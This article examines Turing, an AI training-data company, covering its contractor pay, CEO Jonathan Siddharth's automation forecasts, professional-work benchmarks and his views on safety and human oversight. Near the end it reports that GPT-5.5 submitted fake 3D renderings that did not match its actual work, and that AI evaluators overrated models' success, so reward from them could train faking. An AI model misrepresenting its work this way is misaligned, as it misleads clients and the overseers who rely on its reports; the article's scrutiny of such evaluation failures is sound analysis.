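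For some tasks, the evaluator has to check whether the whole computer ended up in the right state. On The Neon Show, Siddharth gave the example of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line agents, in which the agent may have to install a program or create a spreadsheet. A site that refers people to AI-training jobs, aitrainer.work, has listed a Turing position for someone to train models on this kind of work.

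Turing manages data production through a platform called ALAN, which Siddharth says includes annotation tools, RL environments and AI agents that review and improve what people write. Turing also fine-tunes models on its own data, which should let it check whether a batch of data helps before a lab pays for it.

The SWE-Bench++ paper has the best public evidence on how well AI reviewers work, though it doesn't say whether ALAN uses the same ones. In its comparison, two of Turing's human reviewers missed 1 and 4 percent of the faulty tasks, while GPT-5 missed 63 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 8 percent, but it wrongly flagged 62 percent of the sound tasks, twice the human rate. Those models are old now, but the results explain why Turing kept people in the process.

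### The people who do the work

In April 2026, Turing launched Turing Frontier, a network of experts in the United States. Its listed jobs include director of antibody discovery, battery materials scientist, derivatives executive and chief legal officer. Turing says it checks each person's identity, background and work history. The experts write prompts and help build RL environments and evaluators. Siddharth said the expert's job is moving "from doing the work to training models to do it". Turing promises "generous compensation" in the announcement but gives no figure.

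Turing's advertised pay varies widely. aitrainer.work's *Is Turing Legit?* (2026) puts the rates for experts at $30 to $150 an hour, but the site's copies of Turing's advertisements for workers in poorer countries show much lower rates. *Annotator*, which is open to people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and five other countries, offers $16 an hour for work in science and mathematics. *LLM S3 Annotator (OpenClaw Trajectory Specialist)* offers $21 for reviewing what AI agents did, and *Technical Architect/Cloud Architect* offers $25.

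The site labels these three rates as pay per task, but they may well be hourly. If so, they are between a third and a half of the median advertised rate across 49 platforms, which is $50 an hour according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). Both sites earn money from referrals, so they have a reason to make the work sound attractive.

Even highly qualified workers get little security. AITraining.jobs' *Medical Experts* is a copy of a December 2026 Turing advertisement for licensed doctors in the United States with at least three years' experience after residency. They would check a model's medical answers for at least 20 hours a week over ten weeks, as contractors without paid leave. Turing pays monthly for the hours a manager approves, but the advertisement doesn't state a rate.

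An anonymous trainer made similar complaints in Glassdoor's *Turing project is not reliable* (2026). The reviewer said the pay had been good three years earlier, but Turing now preferred to hire new people at lower flat rates. The reviewer also said that time off was unpaid and that keeping the job depended on how many tasks Turing approved. This is one person's account, though the doctors' advertisement confirms that contractors get no paid leave and need approval for their hours. By contrast, software engineers usually got a raise under Turing's original offer.

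Most reporting on working conditions concerns Turing's competitors. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), which discusses platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, describes well-paid experts whom companies can easily replace. No comparable figures exist for Turing's number of contractors or their average pay.

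The most serious public complaint that names Turing is in Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Trainer / Tasker Misclassification*, an advertisement for clients. The firm says it is investigating Turing, Appen, Mindrift and others for treating employees as independent contractors. It alleges that workers at these companies don't receive the wages they were promised or any pay for training time, but it offers no evidence specific to Turing. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* lists lawsuits against Scale AI and Surge AI, but none against Turing. Bindley (2026), in *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, reported at least seven class actions after a data breach, all against Mercor.

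California law could still cause Turing trouble. A company there that wants to treat workers as contractors must show, among other things, that their work falls outside its usual business. That would be hard for a company whose business is making training data. Clarkson says people outside California may also have claims if the company is headquartered there, as Turing is, but an annotator in Kenya or India would probably find it much harder to bring a case.

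## What Siddharth says about AGI and the need for human data

Turing can sell human data only as long as labs need people to train their models. Siddharth says they will need people for a very long time. He also says AI will soon automate white-collar work, which includes training AI.

### His predictions since 2024

In Semafor's *Inside Turing, the company gathering human data for every major AI company*, published in August 2024, Siddharth described AI agents as still to come and imagined asking one to analyse the top venture capital firms. It would use what it had learned from finance professionals to decide which data mattered, then write a program to collect it. That November he discussed the path to AGI (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) with Biewald (2024) in *What's the path to AGI?*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. They also covered the move beyond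 coding data and systems with a "human in the loop", where a person checks or approves what the AI does.

In December OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and programmers asked online what would happen to their jobs. Siddharth told The Information that o3 and similar models would make engineering 100 times more lucrative.

His boldest prediction is that "within three years, every white-collar job, including the CEO's, will be automated", as Foundation Capital words it in the introduction to its podcast episode with him. The firm gives no date for the episode, but one chapter covers Turing as "Switzerland", a slogan he was using in 2025, so the three years probably end in 2028.

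In October 2025, on Sourcery, he rejected the idea of a "rapid takeoff", a sudden leap in what AI can do, and predicted "steady, continuous progress every step of the way". *Turing CEO, Jonathan Siddharth* (2025), a December episode of another podcast, 20VC, was billed as explaining why 99 percent of knowledge work would be gone in ten years. At Davos a month later, he told Heath (2026), in *What comes after the AI coding boom*, that training and evaluating AI would become one of the most common jobs in the world. He also said that almost all future AI systems would keep a person in the loop.

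In mid-2026, Siddharth told The Neon Show that companies, jobs and education would look "almost unrecognizable" in 2035 or 2036. Managers traditionally supervise seven or eight people, and he thinks that within a decade everyone might run seven or eight companies. He hopes for faster cures, new materials, longer lives and "maybe" interstellar travel, because he believes a shortage of intelligence holds back progress on most of humanity's hardest problems. But many of those problems also take time to solve. A drug trial has to follow patients for months or years, and even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun.

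Siddharth gains if people believe all this. Labs that expect to need experts for years will sign bigger contracts, and companies that fear falling behind may pay Turing to install AI. Turing sponsored the Sourcery show, and Foundation Capital owns part of Turing. Siddharth could still be right about the demand for what he sells, and he sees more of the labs' orders than most forecasters do.

### Four abilities, with coding first

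Siddharth usually uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that can do nearly anything a person does at a computer. He thinks this requires coding, reasoning, tool use (operating other software) and multimodality (handling images, sound and video as well as text). An AI that replaced a bank employee who decides on property loans, for example, would need all four to look at photographs of the building, search a database of past sales, calculate a fair price and judge whether the borrower can repay.

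He puts coding first partly because computers can check code, which makes reinforcement learning work well. Better coding models also speed up AI research. Researchers write a lot of code to try out an idea, so a lab with a better coding model can test more ideas and build its next model sooner. He told The Neon Show that many people see automating AI research as the fastest way to AGI. He says models that improve at coding also improve at unrelated tasks, "for reasons we don't fully understand". He suspects this is because they get better at using tools.

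He also argues that a lot of office work is really coding, and concludes, "You solve coding, you've solved almost everything." For example, if someone asks how AI investing in India differs from AI investing in Silicon Valley, a good model will download records of deals, sort them by sector and write a short program to compare them, even though the user didn't ask for a program.

That goes too far. The model can compare those deals because someone has recorded them in a database. The Neon Show's host, who invests in start-ups before they have any revenue, objected that little data exists on companies that young. Siddharth later suggested giving an agent a budget to pay experts for interviews and recruit people to try a start-up's product. This might work well, but the agent would get its most useful information from the people it hired.

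### Whether the predictions fit together

Siddharth's predictions are consistent only if "automated" means that AI can do the tasks in a job while a person still sets the goals and takes responsibility for the result. If AI instead replaced everyone in white-collar work by 2028, including chief executives, people couldn't each be running seven companies in 2036. Under the first meaning, Turing's head of investor relations, who is supposed to let an agent draft the board presentation, would have an automated job and still be employed. The 99 percent on 20VC would refer to work that people now do by hand. Steady progress is also consistent with this meaning, because a model that improves slightly every month will eventually be good enough for a given task without a sudden leap.

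This is probably what Siddharth means, though it is a much milder claim than the one Foundation Capital advertises. At Davos he said that AI use at the large American companies in the S&P 500 still "rounds down to zero", and someone who believes that can hardly expect those companies to run without office staff two years later.

Siddharth's own remarks weaken even the milder claim. He told The Neon Show that people would remain essential for knowing which problems to solve. But when the host said that models couldn't yet choose problems as a good employee does, Siddharth replied that they soon would, and that with the right software around them they already could. He also described an agent that helps him hire a researcher. It writes the job description, checks the salary against the budget and books the interviews. It asks for his approval at first, but remembers his answers and may not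 ask next time. If agents learn to choose the problems and stop asking for approval, people will have little left to direct.

Steady progress is similarly in tension with automated AI research, because progress should accelerate if better models help build still better ones. Siddharth has a reasonable answer: he names computing power and data as limits on progress alongside research, and researchers who think of ten times as many experiments still need chips to run them.

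### How much professional work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete a paid freelance project. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale AI, one of Turing's competitors. It contains 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

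When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 16 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 8 percent and GPT-5.5 about 6 percent. Some of the gain came from the software around the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for the others.

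If the success rate kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 100 percent in 2027. It almost certainly won't, because the last projects will be the hardest, but the trend counts in Siddharth's favour. The July results also predate newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. On the other hand, few office workers do 3D design. Scale Labs reports that the early successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and finding data.

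GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped create its tasks, which call for documents, slides and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* reports that the best models are approaching the quality of experts' work. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 4.8 an Elo rating of 1890 and GPT-5.5 a rating of 1769, which means that Opus should win about two in three comparisons between them. The ratings don't measure how often either model's work is good enough for an employer.

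Zapier, a company that connects office programs, tests whether agents can carry out tasks in simulated software. The version that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran in July had 657 tasks in copies of 40 programs, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Models got credit only for objectives they met without breaking a rule, and Fable 5 led with 48.6 percent. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* scores the tasks differently and includes newer models. The best results there are 68 percent in marketing and operations, 65 percent in finance and 43 percent in human resources.

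The human resources score is for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had already scored 98 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Siddharth has long complained that many benchmarks test intelligence rather than the ability to do real work, and these results support that complaint. They also suggest that by 2028 AI could do most of the tasks in many office jobs if people check its work. AI is very unlikely to automate every job by then.

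The effects on pay so far don't match what he told The Information about o3. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a UCLA study of 49,610 people who worked through the freelance site Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. Demand also shifted towards cheaper workers. If AI makes every engineer more productive, clients may pay less for each job. But some freelancers benefit. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for projects that involve AI.

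By 2026 Siddharth was more careful about this. He told The Neon Show that a growing company would want more engineers, but a company that treats engineering as a cost would need fewer.

Other prominent people in AI have made forecasts for roughly the same years. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that white-collar jobs had 12 to 18 months left, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. The Free Press Journal (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance that "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, would arrive before 2028, according to Digg (2026).

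| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What he expects | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddharth, as Foundation Capital words it | probably 2025 | automation of every white-collar job | about 2028 |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI takes over white-collar jobs | February to August 2027 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | probably before 2028 |

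Siddharth's date is no longer unusual as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. But Hassabis and Legg are predicting abilities, and companies may take years to use them. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed a forecast that separates ability from use. It gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be intelligent enough by 2027 to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs. In its central scenario, AI could then take up to ten more years to do half of them.

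### The argument for human data

Siddharth told Sourcery that the internet data used for pre-training was "used up like three years ago", so labs need people to create new data. He also said that "the era of sweatshop data labeling is over", meaning that labs no longer gain much from large numbers of people doing simple tasks. He says models now need to learn from specialists, or as he put it in Turing's *Leading the Next Era of AI and Human Advancement* (2025), "frontier data needs frontier humans". In The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering*, he predicts that a model trained this way will surpass even someone at the top of physics, computer science and data science at once.

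Siddharth concludes that as long as computing power and data keep growing, "the demand for what we do is unlimited". This is partly circular, because data can't keep growing unless someone wants it. More computing power also doesn't have to mean more human data, since in reinforcement learning a lab can use the extra power for more attempts at the tasks it already has.

Siddharth uses AlphaZero to explain reinforcement learning, but it is also a case in which a lab stopped needing human data. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, on the games of expert players. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, and it became stronger than AlphaGo. It needed no expert to judge its moves, because the rules of Go determine who wins.

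Coding is moving in the same direction. Turing built its SWE-Bench++ tasks mostly with software, and *Tmax* releases its generated environments for free. People wrote the code behind Turing's tasks, but they did so for their own projects, so Turing did not have to commission it. That code does seem valuable, because examples based on it slightly improved a small model in Turing's own experiment. But a model produced those examples, using hints from the programmers' work.

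Siddharth's argument is much stronger for work without a clear right answer. The rules of Go determine who won, but someone has to decide what a good board presentation looks like. The best evidence that AI can't yet judge such work without people comes from the Remote Labor Index, for which the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human evaluators with AI. The AI evaluators ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, as 新智元 reported. For one 3D project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings that didn't match the object it had built, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. A lab that trained a model on the AI evaluators' scores could easily have rewarded it for faking.

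So labs will probably need expert judgment for years, but their demand for it has limits. Labs can use one expert's rubric to score thousands of attempts, and once a model has mastered a kind of work, the lab has little reason to buy more data on it. Demand depends on how much work models still do badly and can't judge for themselves. There is plenty now, but if AI replaced every white-collar worker by 2028, there would be almost none, and Turing's lab business would disappear. Siddharth's prediction that millions of people will train and evaluate AI can come true only if the strong version of his jobs forecast is wrong.

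Even if demand lasts, Turing may not get much of it. The Information has argued that start-ups selling data and RL environments have no lasting protection from competitors. Individual researchers at some labs sign their own contracts, worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars each, so a newcomer can grow quickly. 20VC put Turing's ARR at $350 million in December 2025, only a sixth more than Turing reported for 2024, and Mercor has grown far faster.

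### What he says about safety

Siddharth mostly treats safety as a matter of good engineering. He told The Neon Show that Turing was investing in cybersecurity so that models could find weaknesses in software safely and write more secure code. When Turing builds a system for a large company, he wants a record of what the AI did and a person who can step in.

On Sourcery, Siddharth said he worried less about a sudden takeoff than about companies that "don't deploy these systems quickly enough" and lose to competitors that do. A bank that adopts AI late may lose customers, but people who fear a takeoff are worried about AI that nobody can control. If progress is steady, as he expects, people will have more time to notice and fix problems, but they will still have to do that work. On The Neon Show he gave Turing's mission as "to accelerate superintelligence" and didn't discuss whether people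 could control AI far more capable than they are.

His main safeguard is the person in the loop, who can help only by catching mistakes. Under his rule of "agent first, human second", an employee may have to check far more work than she could have produced herself. Siddharth acknowledges that a week of an agent's code is hard to review because the reviewer has to know where to look, and he expects AI to help. But AI reviewers have missed serious faults, and a person in a hurry could miss them too. For example, a reviewer who looked only at the pictures would have approved GPT-5.5's fake renderings.
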